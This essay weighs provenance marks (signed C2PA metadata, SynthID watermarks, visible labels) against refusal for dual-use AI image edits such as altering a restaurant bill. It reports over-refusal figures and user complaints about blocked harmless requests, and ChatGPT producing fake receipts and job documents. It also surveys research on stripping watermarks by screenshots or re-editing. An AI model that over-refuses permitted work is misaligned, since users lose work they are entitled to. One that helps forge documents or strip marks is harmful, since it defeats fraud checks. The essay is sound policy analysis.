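# Can provenance marking substitute for refusal in dual-use image editing?

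## Image edits with honest and harmful uses, and two ways of dealing with them

An AI image editor changes a picture according to an instruction in ordinary words. The user uploads a photograph, types "make the sky overcast" or "translate the sign into French", and gets back a photograph that looks the same except for that change. Most requests are harmless. But many edits are dual-use, meaning they can serve an honest purpose or be used for fraud or abuse. Examples include putting a new date on a receipt, a new name on a certificate, or different clothes on a person. A company that runs an editor can refuse such a request, or it can make the edit and add a provenance mark, which is any signal attached to the picture or hidden in it that lets other people learn where the picture came from. People disagree about how far marking can substitute for refusal.

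Researchers usually describe image editing as a function, I_tgt = f(I_src, c), where I_src is the source image, c is the instruction and I_tgt is the edited image (*Text-Vision Co-Instructed Image Editing*, 2026). The output is a whole new picture, so an editor may alter things that nobody mentioned. In *Rethinking Where to Edit*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a model that beautified a person in one picture and moved an elephant in another without being told to. In *WeEdit*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when text edits were complex, leading models often blurred or invented characters. Commercial editors keep improving, however. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reported in September that the latest version kept people and pets looking like themselves much better than its predecessor and allowed more detailed edits.

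Suppose a user uploads a photo of a restaurant bill for 42 euros and asks the editor to change the total to 142. The user might be a teacher who trains auditors and wants a doctored bill for the class to find, or a diner who wants an employer to pay back 100 euros that nobody spent. If they are careful, either will also have the editor raise the price of a dish or two so that the items add up. The editor gets the same photo and the same request from both, and returns the same picture. They differ in what they do with it afterwards. The teacher puts it in a training slide, while the diner sends it to a checker, the person or organisation that decides whether to accept a submitted image or document. Here the checker is the employer's accounts department.

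### Three kinds of provenance mark

Signed metadata is a record that the editing software stores in the image file and signs cryptographically. In practice this means Content Credentials, the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) sets out how software should record an AI change to an existing picture. For the bill, the list of actions begins with "opened" and a reference to the uploaded photograph as the parent of the new file. The next entry records the edit, with the time, the tool's name and version, and a code showing that generative AI did the work. The software also computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short string that changes if anybody alters the file at all. This hash is the "hard binding" between record and picture,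 and C2PA (2025) requires it in every record alongside the list of actions. Finally, the software gathers references to all these statements into a claim and signs it with a private key.

The checker needs a mark reader, which is software that looks for a provenance mark. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, verifies the signature, and checks whether the certificate behind the signature comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. A time-stamp from a trusted authority can establish that the file and its record existed at a given moment. If everything matches, the checker knows who signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. If the employee then changes 142 to 192 in an ordinary paint program, either the hash will no longer match or the program will have dropped the record.

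None of this shows whether the bill is true. C2PA disclaims any such judgement in its explainer. A valid record is well-formed, untampered and from a known signer, but the picture may still be false. How much a checker can learn about the edit depends on what the toolmaker chose to record. The standard allows a record to include a map of the regions that AI changed, and even the user's prompt. But OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells users that its signals include no details about the user or the prompt, and that a signal alone does not show how far its tools generated or edited the content. The code for a picture's source can also be imprecise. C2PA has one code for a picture made entirely by AI and another for a photograph that AI has altered, yet its own sample record of an altered picture uses the "entirely AI" code, so only the "opened" entry shows that the edit started from an existing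 picture.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot does not include it, and converting or uploading the file may remove it. Adding a record is optional, so its absence proves little. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

An invisible watermark is embedded in the pixels, so it does not depend on the file keeping its metadata. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder and a decoder that are trained together. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a watermarked copy, keeping the perceptual difference between the two within a small limit. The decoder gives any picture a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a watermark. During training, the developers randomly alter the encoded pictures, for example by cropping, rotating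 or compressing them, so that the decoder learns to detect the watermark after everyday changes.

The choice of threshold κ matters because a few unmarked pictures score high by chance. Gowal and colleagues first fix the tolerable rate of false alarms, then set the threshold to meet it. They used a rate of 0.1 percent in their comparison with rival watermarks. At that rate, an insurer running 100,000 unmarked photographs through the reader should expect about 100 false alarms. A lower threshold would detect more watermarks weakened by cropping or compression, but would also raise more false alarms. The operator can also let the reader abstain. The reader then compares the picture's score with those of a stored set of unmarked pictures and a stored set of marked ones, and gives no verdict if the score would be ordinary in both sets.

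A watermark can also carry a short message. The SynthID version for outside partners holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture, enough for an identifier but not for an edit history. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification offers a way around this limit by allowing a watermark to hold a reference to a signed record kept elsewhere, which a checker can look up after the file has lost its own copy. Without such a record, a positive reading on the altered bill is evidence that a certain company's tool processed the picture, but it does not show whether the tool added one digit or invented the restaurant. A negative reading does not show that the bill is genuine, because the signal may have degraded or the user may have chosen an editor that adds no such watermark.

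Mark readers therefore differ from forensic detectors, which need no mark and estimate from the pixels whether AI generated or altered an image. Gowal and colleagues consider these detectors generally less reliable, and point out that even a good one would not usually identify the exact source.

The simple case is a visible label, which is words or a symbol on the image or beside it, such as SPECIMEN printed across the teacher's bill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required clear labelling of deepfakes, meaning lifelike AI-made or AI-altered content that passes for real (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission's code of practice suggests free icons for these labels. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice to help label content* lists one for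 deepfakes, one for entirely AI-generated content and one for partly AI-made content.

People can see a label without special software, which is its great advantage over hidden marks. But no signature ties it to the picture, so anyone can crop it off an altered bill or add one to a genuine bill. An icon is too small to show that the total used to be 42, but a caption could include this. OpenAI tells its customers that metadata and watermarks do not replace visible labels where the law requires them.

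### Where a service can refuse

Refusal means that the service declines to make the edit or blocks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three points where this can happen in the company's current editor. A language model can turn down the request before any image generation starts. A monitoring model then examines the uploaded image and the text, both separately and together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can combine into a malicious edit. A final check examines the finished image.

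The request, the upload and the output give the service different evidence. A user who types "for my expense claim" reveals the fraud in the request, but few fraudsters will do that. The upload can be decisive when the service has a flat rule about what it shows. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), for example, reports that OpenAI barred all edits to uploaded photorealistic images of children, whatever the instruction. The classifier behind that rule recognised 97 percent of such images in a test set, but about one in five of its "child" labels was wrong, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. A check on the output catches a forbidden picture however the user worded the request. It helps little with the restaurant bill, because the auditor's copy and the claimant's copy are the same picture. Unless the user states a purpose and the service believes it, the service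 can only refuse both edits or allow both.

The 2025 addendum reports a measurement of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to trick the system. With blocks on prompts and outputs only, the system avoided producing forbidden images in 95.5 percent of cases. When the chat model could refuse as well, that figure rose to 97.1 percent, but the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. Those conversations were hard cases by design, and on prompts meant to reflect real-world use, the score for not refusing permitted requests fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent.

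### The fake receipts of 2025

The addendum accompanied the image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Unlike the company's earlier image models, this one could put text into a picture reliably and transform uploaded pictures. Within days people were using it to make fake receipts. A 29 March post on X complained that too many real-world checks relied on images as proof and said that era was over.

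Early fake receipts varied in quality. Black Dot Research's *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025) examined one from X and found it unconvincing because the text did not bend with the wrinkles in the paper. A French user reportedly got a much better result by asking ChatGPT to edit the text of a real restaurant receipt, which is almost exactly the case of the 42-euro bill. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* similarly found that fakes could look too clean and sometimes contained arithmetic errors, and that the most effective method was to have ChatGPT recreate an existing receipt and then change the prices.

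For Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool*, a reporter used the tool to make a fake receipt for two coffees at a real café chain, which was poor at first but more believable after some prompting. The reporter also obtained a fake document showing that Apple had hired someone as a software engineer, with the salary included. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* described forged flight cancellations, bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions. It focused more on the volume of forgeries than on their quality, because anyone could now make in seconds what could take an expert hours with ordinary editing software. The Decoder expected problems where organisations check documents only briefly, as with small compensation claims or the first screening of job applicants.

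OpenAI defended its policy. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible". Another, Taya Christianson, told TechCrunch that fake receipts could have a legitimate use in teaching financial literacy. The company told TechRadar that all its images included C2PA metadata marking them as AI-generated. It also said that it monitored image generations on and off its platform, using internal tools to recognise its own output, and took action when it found violations of its usage policies.

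OpenAI was probably not claiming that metadata was enough, since the addendum concedes that there is no single solution to provenance and OpenAI was already refusing some forgeries outright. When the Axios reporter asked for a replica of a New Jersey driver's licence, ChatGPT declined and offered a generic template with a fictional name, which was not very believable. ChatGPT was therefore willing to fake a receipt and a job offer but not a licence, and the replies that Axios and TechRadar printed do not explain the difference.

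Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave some of the reasoning behind the general policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), an essay from launch week. Jang described a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm. Staff at an AI company, Jang argued, should not decide what people may create, and small everyday benefits should not have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases. Because it lacked clear guidelines, the model had previously refused requests such as making a person in a picture look heavier. However, the essay is a general case for permissiveness and does not mention receipts or metadata, so it does not address whether a mark makes a risky edit acceptable.

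The Decoder noted that checking an image's provenance metadata requires a special tool, and TechRadar's writer objected that exporting an image without the metadata is "a one-click job". However, the researchers and security vendors Axios consulted in April 2025 had not yet seen a clear case of fraudsters using images from OpenAI's new image tool. OpenAI later announced a second mark for its images, the SynthID watermark, which does not depend on metadata, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026). Its current editor combines both marks with refusals.

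### The two positions

On one view, a service may change the 42 on the bill to 142 for anyone who asks, as long as the output carries a mark showing that AI made it. The person training auditors gets the teaching material, and the accounts department can find out that the bill went through an AI editor. Dealing with deception is then left to whoever checks the bill and to the rules that punish fraud.

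On the other view, a service must refuse some edits no matter how they would be marked. Someone deceived by an edited picture may never see the mark, and some pictures, such as a sexualised edit of a real person, can do harm even when viewers know they are fake.

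## The arguments: when a label could do the work of a refusal

The case for marking starts with the people whom refusals hurt, such as the teacher whose request looks just like the dishonest diner's. Joanne Jang, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, argues that developers tend to overlook this loss because people notice a harmful picture but never hear about the useful ones that a filter prevented. Jang gives the example of the swastika, which can have a legitimate place in teaching, so OpenAI chose to work on telling its uses apart instead of banning it. Even Jang would not allow every edit, however. OpenAI kept tighter limits for anyone under 18 and created an opt-out list for people who do not want its models to depict them.

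*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) found that the filters of generative AI products widely blocked malicious requests, but that their mistakes and the poor support afterwards often frustrated users. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, a summary of research on more than a thousand Reddit posts, mentions fiction writers whose historical and fantasy stories were blocked for violence. People who post about moderation on Reddit are not a random sample of users, so this is better evidence of what problems refusals cause than of how large those problems are.

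Another argument for marking is that people could always forge things without AI. In *Faking Receipts with AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) recalls that faking a receipt once took special paper and printers, and that a British company advertised this as a service. Later it took some artistic skill with a computer, and now AI can do it all. If forgers still have the older methods, a refusal by an AI editor removes only one of their options. But Schneier's history also supports refusal, because each step made forgery easier, and someone who would never have learned to alter a receipt in a paint program may well ask a chatbot to do it.

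Another argument is displacement, in which users move to a tool that neither refuses nor marks. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* makes this argument about text watermarks. A dedicated cheat can choose a service outside the European Union's jurisdiction that adds no watermark, or run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot enforce marks or refusals. This counts against marks as much as against refusals, so supporters of marking need a narrower version of the argument. A forger who is refused knows at once to look elsewhere, but an invisible watermark gives a casual forger no reason to leave, so refusing may lead to an unmarked forgery instead of a marked one.

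Finally, supporters of marking can argue that the deceiver is to blame. OpenAI's usage policies ban fraud, as TechCrunch pointed out in 2025 when it asked why ChatGPT would make fake receipts. In effect, OpenAI allowed the edit but banned its fraudulent use. Society treats printers and paint programs the same way. But punishment comes after the loss, and only if somebody notices the fraud.

Those who favour refusal reply that the forger controls the file. Once the diner has downloaded the altered bill, only the diner decides what happens to it before an employer sees it, and which employer that is. Schneier quotes a *Financial Times* report on software that companies use to check expense claims. Because taking a screenshot removes the metadata, the software also checks details such as repeated server names and other information about the employee's trip.

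Marks might even help forgers whose images have none. The digital-rights group EFF expects most images on the internet to carry neither a watermark nor metadata vouching for them, but people may still take a missing mark as a sign that an image is genuine. The AI researcher Stuart Russell proposed to the US Senate that every AI image have a bright red border. Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (2023) discusses this proposal and warns that such laws could increase trust in fakes without the border. Ziv (2026) raises a similar worry in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* about false confidence in content marked as genuine.

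Distinguishing the ways an edit can cause harm resolves much of this disagreement. An edit may deceive a public that can look the image up, deceive a single checker whom the forger has chosen, or harm the person shown in it without deceiving anyone.

### Deceiving a public that can look the image up

Marking is strongest here because only a few viewers need to check. If 1,000 people see a fake news photograph and each independently has a 1% chance of looking for a mark, at least one of them will almost certainly look, and that person can tell the others.

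The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has repeatedly preferred labels in such cases. The Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerned a clip of Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, which somebody had looped to make it look like he was touching her inappropriately. The Board let the clip stay up, reasoning that less restrictive measures than removal, such as a label on the clip, could usually keep viewers from being misled. In its published response, also titled *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta agreed to keep manipulated media up with labels unless the media broke another rule.

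The Biden clip was made without AI, however, so no AI editor would have left a mark on it. The Board objected to rules that depend on the editing technique, noting that most phones can edit content and that edits made without AI are not necessarily less misleading. This gives platforms a reason to label any seriously misleading edit, but the maker of an AI editor can mark only the edits made with its own tool.

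A label also has to be applied in time. The Oversight Board's March 2026 decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* dealt with a fake video of destroyed buildings in Haifa, which a Facebook page posted two days into the June 2025 war. Several commenters pointed out that the video was made with AI, and six users reported it, but it still got more than 700,000 views. Meta could automatically label only still images and relied on users to disclose AI use in videos. Its policy staff looked at the post only after the Board took the case, and by then they thought it was too late for a label to matter. The Board held that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label. It did not call for removing the video as deceptive, because it believes that being misleading is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression. Some members also wanted Meta to stop recommending such posts.

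So labels can, in principle, work well against public deception, and the main complaint in the Haifa case is that labelling was slow. Refusal would work badly by comparison, because an editor that refused every lifelike picture of a damaged city would also stop film-makers and satirists, and someone could still make the Haifa picture with another tool.

### Deceiving one chosen checker

The forged restaurant bill has an audience of one. If the employer's accounts department does not look for a mark, no crowd of other viewers will do it instead. For a mark to stop the fraud, four things must all happen:

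- The editor puts a mark on the forged bill (0.9).
- The mark survives until the bill reaches the checker (0.7).
- The checker looks for it (0.2).
- The checker, having found it, acts on it, for instance by asking for the card statement, and so discovers the fraud (0.9).

The probabilities are invented for illustration. Each one is conditional on the steps before it, so they multiply:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.1134

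The employer catches about 11 of every 100 forgers and pays the other 89, even though three of the four numbers look reasonable.

A refusal depends on fewer steps than a label. If the service refuses 85 percent of forgers, and 60 percent of those refused succeed with another tool, refusal stops 0.85 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.34, or 34 percent, of forgers. Of 100 forgers, 15 get the bill from the service, 51 get it elsewhere and 34 give up. These numbers are also illustrative, and the table changes one of them at a time.

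| Policy | Change | Forgeries stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | None | 11% |
| Mark | Every forged bill gets a mark | 13% |
| Mark | Every mark survives | 16% |
| Mark | Every checker looks | 57% |
| Mark | Every checker who finds a mark acts | 13% |
| Refuse | None | 34% |
| Refuse | Service refuses every forger | 40% |
| Refuse | Only 30% of those refused succeed elsewhere | 60% |
| Refuse | 90% of those refused succeed elsewhere | 9% |

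With these numbers, getting accounts departments to check for the mark more often would matter much more than making the watermark perfect. Marking would stop as many forgeries as refusal if checkers looked about 60 percent of the time. The effect of refusal depends mostly on how many refused forgers succeed elsewhere. If more than about 87 percent did, marking would stop more forgeries than refusal even if checkers looked only one time in five.

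The simple multiplication somewhat overstates how much marking helps, because forgers can choose who receives the forgery. A diner who knows that one client's accounts department scans receipts can send the bill to another client. If the chance that the recipient checks for a mark falls from 0.2 to 0.05, marking stops under 3 percent of forgeries. Forgers can also switch tools to avoid marks. If 30 percent of them moved to a tool that leaves no mark, the original 11 percent would fall to 8. The refusal calculation assumes that nobody catches the 51 forgeries made with other tools, which is too pessimistic if some of those tools add their own marks.

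A service can also combine refusal with marking. If it marks the 15 forgeries that it fails to refuse, the marks stop about two more, for a total of 36 in 100. Marking adds little here because refusal has already pushed most of the remaining forgers to other tools.

This does not yet count the honest users. The service cannot tell the teacher's request from the diner's, so it presumably refuses 85 percent of honest requests for this edit as well. It would then refuse 2.5 honest users for every forgery it stopped if teachers and forgers were equally common, and 25 if there were ten honest users for every forger. Some of those honest users would find another tool too, and the refusal would only have wasted their time. The case for refusing therefore depends heavily on how rare the honest uses of an edit are. A teacher can print SPECIMEN across a fake bill and lose nothing, so a service could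 instead allow the edit only with a large visible label that would make the image useless for fraud.

### Can a watermark withstand someone who wants it gone?

Most of the theory concerns the survival link. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark withstands only a stated set of changes, such as pixel changes up to a certain size. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible for images as well as text.

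Both assumptions refer to a quality function Q(x, y), which scores from 0 to 1 how well an output y answers a prompt x. The first is that the attacker can judge this quality, which is usually justified on the grounds that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. The second is that the attacker can make random changes to an output. Each change must have a real chance of maintaining or improving the quality, and repeated changes must be able to reach the whole range of good outputs, so that the final output hardly depends on the starting one.

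Under these assumptions, for any watermark with a low rate of false alarms, an efficient attacker can turn a marked output y into an output y′ such that Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) and the mark reader will probably find no mark in y′. If the reader finds a mark in unmarked outputs at a rate ε, the attacker's best possible chance of success is 1 − ε. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees about half of that, or 45 percent when ε is 10 percent, and a version with a stronger second assumption comes as close to 1 − ε as one likes. The attack works even if the watermark's key is secret and the attacker's model is less capable than the one that made the picture.

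The attacker only needs an unmarked picture that is as good as the marked one, even if the details differ. A forger, for example, needs a believable bill for 142 euros, and the exact grain of the paper doesn't matter.

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which can catch people who make no effort to remove them. Zhang and colleagues also expect them to make some misuse harder or less convenient. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, though in that case there is no room for a watermark either. For an edited bill, the assumption is plausible but not guaranteed, because the restaurant, the dishes and the new total are fixed while the light and the texture can vary. The theorem also sets no practical limit on the number of changes an attacker would need for a real photograph. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), a plain-language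 account of the result by three of the researchers, describes their attack as a proof of concept that works neither perfectly nor very efficiently. The three nevertheless expect the balance to shift towards the attacker, since more capable models make both assumptions easier to satisfy and do not make watermarks easier to embed.

Critics have challenged each assumption. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the first fails for computer programs, because checking that a program does exactly what a prompt asked is related to the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve. This argument does not help much with receipts, because the forger can check the bill by looking at it. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) re-examines the second assumption and points out that it is hard for an attacker to know when enough changes have accumulated, which seems the more serious objection for images.

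Other theoretical work is consistent with the original result. *CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that no image watermark can have all four of these properties: the reader ignores unmarked images, it recognises marked ones, nobody without the key can tell the two apart, and the mark survives every change that preserves quality. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves a positive result against a more limited attacker. Someone who tries to learn a watermark's secret by submitting images to the reader can recover part of it only up to a random rotation. This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, because the attacker in that theorem never has to consult the reader.

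The theorem implies that engineers cannot make the survival link equal to 1 against a determined forger. It does not show that the link is low for an ordinary diner who knows nothing about watermarks. It also does not cover signed metadata, because a forger can remove the record without changing the picture.

### A mark shows that AI was used

Even if the mark survives and the accounts department checks for it, a correct reading can mislead. Signed metadata produces no false positives, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), but an editor may also mark pictures from honest people who used AI to straighten a crumpled receipt, remove a shadow or sharpen faint print.

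Take 1,000,000 receipts, of which 5,000 are forgeries made with an AI editor. With the probabilities used above, 90 percent of the forgeries get a mark and 70 percent of those marks survive, which leaves 5,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 3,150 forgeries with a readable mark. Suppose also that 2 percent of the 995,000 honest receipts carry a mark after routine AI clean-up. That is 19,900. The share of marked receipts that are forged is then

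3,150 / (3,150 + 19,900) = 0.137

or about 14 percent. Roughly six out of seven marked receipts are honest, although the reader has made no mistakes. The mark is still informative, because it raises the probability of forgery from 0.5 percent to nearly 14. That justifies a question to the employee but certainly not an accusation. An unmarked receipt is forged about 0.2 percent of the time, so its lack of a mark is only mildly reassuring, and 1,850 forgeries are still in that pile.

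The result depends strongly on how common honest AI editing is. If 10 percent of honest receipts carried marks, only about 3 percent of marked receipts would be forged. As phones and office software add AI clean-up, an "AI was used" mark will become less useful to the checker for spotting forgeries.

Marking therefore burdens honest people too. If the checkers look at 20 percent of these receipts and act on 90 percent of the marks they find, they stop 567 forgeries and question 3,582 honest employees, or about six for each forgery. Answering a question is a smaller burden than losing an edit, as long as the checker treats the mark only as a reason to ask. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that a watermark on text can show that a machine helped with a report but not who did the thinking, and that problems arise when an employer or recruiter treats it as proof of cheating. *Watermarks are statistical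 signals, not authenticity layers* explains that signed records do not establish intent by themselves either.

A more detailed mark would help, such as a signed record with a map of the changed regions, which C2PA's standard allows. If such records let the accounts department set aside 90 percent of the honest clean-ups while keeping all the marked forgeries, forgeries would rise from 14 to 61 percent of the marked images left to check. This works only if the metadata survives, and the 0.7 in the example would probably be too generous for metadata alone. Somebody also has to present the details clearly. Meta told the Oversight Board that it still had "meaningful work ahead" in helping users distinguish content made entirely by AI from content that AI had partly edited.

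### Harm that needs no deception

Better marks and more careful checkers would improve the result in the forged-bill example. With a sexualised edit of a real person, most of the harm would remain even if all four links were set to 1. Even if everyone who sees the picture knows it is fake, the person in it still has to live with others looking at it and sharing it.

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) is close to a direct test of the label view. One nude image, resembling an Indian public figure, was posted with hashtags indicating that it was AI-generated, by an Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI images of Indian women. Another, resembling an American public figure, appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations. Viewers of both had in effect been told that the images were AI-generated, but the Board still held that removal was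 the only effective way to protect the women. It contrasted the images with the Biden clip, for which it had recommended a label, because here the harm came from sharing and viewing the image and "not solely" from misleading people.

The Oversight Board reached the same conclusion in June 2026 in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, which concerned an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The user who appealed said the video impersonated a friend, who had not consented and had already closed her account. Meta restricted the video to adults, but the Board ordered its removal and rejected both a label and an age limit as insufficient.

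The words "not solely" imply that a label could still help. Without one, some viewers would believe the picture is real, and a label may spare the victim the damage this causes. But how much it spares her depends on how people react, which we can't determine by reasoning about marks.

These decisions are about hosting posts, so they don't by themselves show that an editor should refuse to make the picture. One could accept everything the Board says and still leave the matter to platforms, but platforms act late, while a refusal comes before there is anything to share. In the Indian case, Meta's system closed both the user's report and the appeal without a review. In the 2026 case, two users reported the video within days, but Meta's specialists examined it only when the Board raised it. The Board has also asked developers of large models to build safeguards into their systems, and it noted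 in its 2026 decision that the European Union has agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate such images without consent.

Refusal is less effective here, as it is with receipts, because a user refused by one company can look for a "nudification" app. But that doesn't make marking a better substitute. If 60 percent of refused users succeed elsewhere, refusal has still protected the intended victims of the other 40 percent, while a mark would not have kept the finished pictures of them from being viewed and shared.

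Marks can still help with removal in these cases. The Board regards AI-made sexualised impersonation as non-consensual by default, and wants Meta to read and display Content Credentials partly to get a more reliable sign that AI made or altered such content. Removal would then depend less on the victim finding and reporting every copy herself.

The harder problem for supporters of refusal is where to draw the line. In 2024 the Board accepted that presuming a lack of consent might occasionally remove an image made with consent, but replied that Meta's existing rule against sexualised photo manipulation already rested on that presumption. The right rule for pictures without nudity is less clear. The human rights group Witness told the Board about a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which could be especially harmful in Bangladesh and might not be actionable elsewhere. The Board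 also cites the reported killing of an 18-year-old woman in Pakistan by her father and uncle after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. An editor that refuses only nudity would have made that picture, but a rule against putting any woman next to any man would also block ordinary family photographs.

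## Laboratory tests: whether marks survive, can be removed and can be forged

The forged-bill example guessed that 70 percent of marks survive until the bill reaches the accounts department. Laboratory tests provide measured survival rates for particular marks under particular treatments. These range from almost 100 percent to zero, depending mainly on how hard someone tries to remove the mark.

### Ordinary handling

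Signed metadata needs little testing, because a screenshot creates a new file without the record. An invisible watermark should be more likely to survive, and the most thorough published test is Google DeepMind's test of its own watermark, SynthID. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 kinds of change that anyone can make on a phone or computer and that leave the picture usable. The changes fall into six groups: colour shifts, noise, overlays such as text or logos, quality loss such as compression, spatial changes such as cropping and rotation, and combinations of these. They ran the test once with the strength of each change chosen at random from a plausible range, and once with every change at its most severe value.

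At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the reader detected the watermark in 99.98 percent of pictures in the random run and 99.72 percent in the severe run. Its lowest rate was 98.06 percent, on severe combinations of changes. The strongest rival overall, Meta's WAM watermark, scored 90.62 percent in the random run, 83.37 percent in the severe run and 55.96 percent on severe combinations.

Such scores depend on which changes the testers include. StegaStamp, an older watermark, survived compression and noise perfectly, but its detector found it only about a quarter of the time after spatial changes. Gowal and colleagues complain that earlier benchmarks often left out simple changes such as small rotations. Their own tests may somewhat overstate SynthID's robustness, since the same team chose the changes and trained the system to withstand changes of this kind. Even so, the miss rate was well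 under 1 percent, so SynthID could do much worse on other changes and still perform well. The headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) largely agrees, and adds that the watermark does not solve AI misinformation.

Detecting a watermark is easier than reading the message in it. In the random run the reader got 99.59 percent of the message bits right, but on severe combinations only 89.46 percent. The message has 136 bits, so if errors were independent, the chance of reading all of them correctly would be

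0.8946^136 ≈ 0.0000003

An operator can improve on this by embedding a shorter message with built-in repetition, which the test did not use. But a badly damaged picture may still show that an AI tool processed it even when the identifier is unreadable and the link to any stored record of the edit is lost.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to documents. Gowal and colleagues chose photographs because they considered realistic images the most likely source of misinformation. They describe black-and-white images, logos in a few flat colours and sparse drawings as corner cases, where the watermark may become visible or fragile. They also say an operator can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A certificate exported as black text on a white page has very little texture to hide a signal in, unlike a photograph of a crumpled bill on a tablecloth, so I would not assume the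 99.72 percent holds for it without a separate test.

According to Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), some edits in its photo app may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as recolouring a small flower in the background. Adding the digit that turns 42 into 142 could well be an even smaller edit.

Developers could make watermarks more robust by allowing them to be visible. StegaStamp left visible flaws more often than any other mark in Google's study. Google's team instead aimed for a watermark that its own staff, comparing marked and unmarked pictures side by side, could pick out only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Companies compete on picture quality, so they have a strong reason to keep watermarks faint.

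### A second pass through an AI editor

An AI editor redraws the whole picture, whereas cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. Someone who gets a marked image of a bill from one service and asks another editor to change the lighting may therefore remove the first service's mark without meaning to.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, measured this with three research watermarks. VINE and TrustMark each hide 100 bits in an existing picture, while SleeperMark hides 48 bits in a picture as a model generates it. The researchers edited the marked pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that follows written instructions. They counted a mark as detected if at least 63 of the 100 bits, or 33 of the 48, matched the original message. Random bits would match that well at most about 1 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows the results after they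 retrained the editor to preserve marks, a method they call SafeMark.

| Watermark | Pictures | Detected after a normal edit | Detected after an edit with SafeMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | Bedrooms | 23.9% | 100% |
| VINE | Churches | 42.2% | 100% |
| VINE | General photographs | 65.0% | 100% |
| TrustMark | Bedrooms | 16.1% | 100% |
| TrustMark | Churches | 41.7% | 99.4% |
| TrustMark | General photographs | 60.6% | 98.9% |
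| SleeperMark | Bedrooms | 17.8% | 99.4% |
| SleeperMark | Churches | 33.9% | 100% |
| SleeperMark | General photographs | 75.0% | 97.8% |

All three marks had survived compression and blurring when no AI editor was involved. Each set had only 30 test pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall loss is too large to be chance. The general photographs kept more of their marks, probably because their instructions changed the style or lighting or added something small, such as a butterfly, while the bedroom and church instructions replaced the type of scene. If so, changing the total on a bill might damage the mark even less, but Wu and colleagues tested neither documents nor SynthID. The loss also depends on the editor. An older one, DiffusionCLIP, left 95 to 100 percent of the same three kinds of mark detectable.

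Retraining the readers on edited pictures made little difference. Wu and colleagues retrained the VINE and TrustMark readers on up to 3,200 edited bedroom pictures. On new bedroom edits, the retrained readers found only 15.0 to 23.3 percent of the marks, within five percentage points of the original readers, because they had memorised the training pictures.

Information theory offers an explanation. Suppose the message consists of B random bits, and the edited picture retains I bits of information about it. Then the probability P of getting at least part of the message wrong satisfies

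P ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/B

If only 20 bits of information survive from a 100-bit message, any reader will get the full message wrong at least 79 percent of the time. Nobody directly measured how much information survived the edit. The failed retraining is good evidence that the edit destroyed the information, but a very different reader might still find some of it.

SafeMark changes the editor instead. During training, the editor tries to minimise

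L = λ₁‖x_ref − x_edit‖₁ + λ₂ max(0, τ − A)

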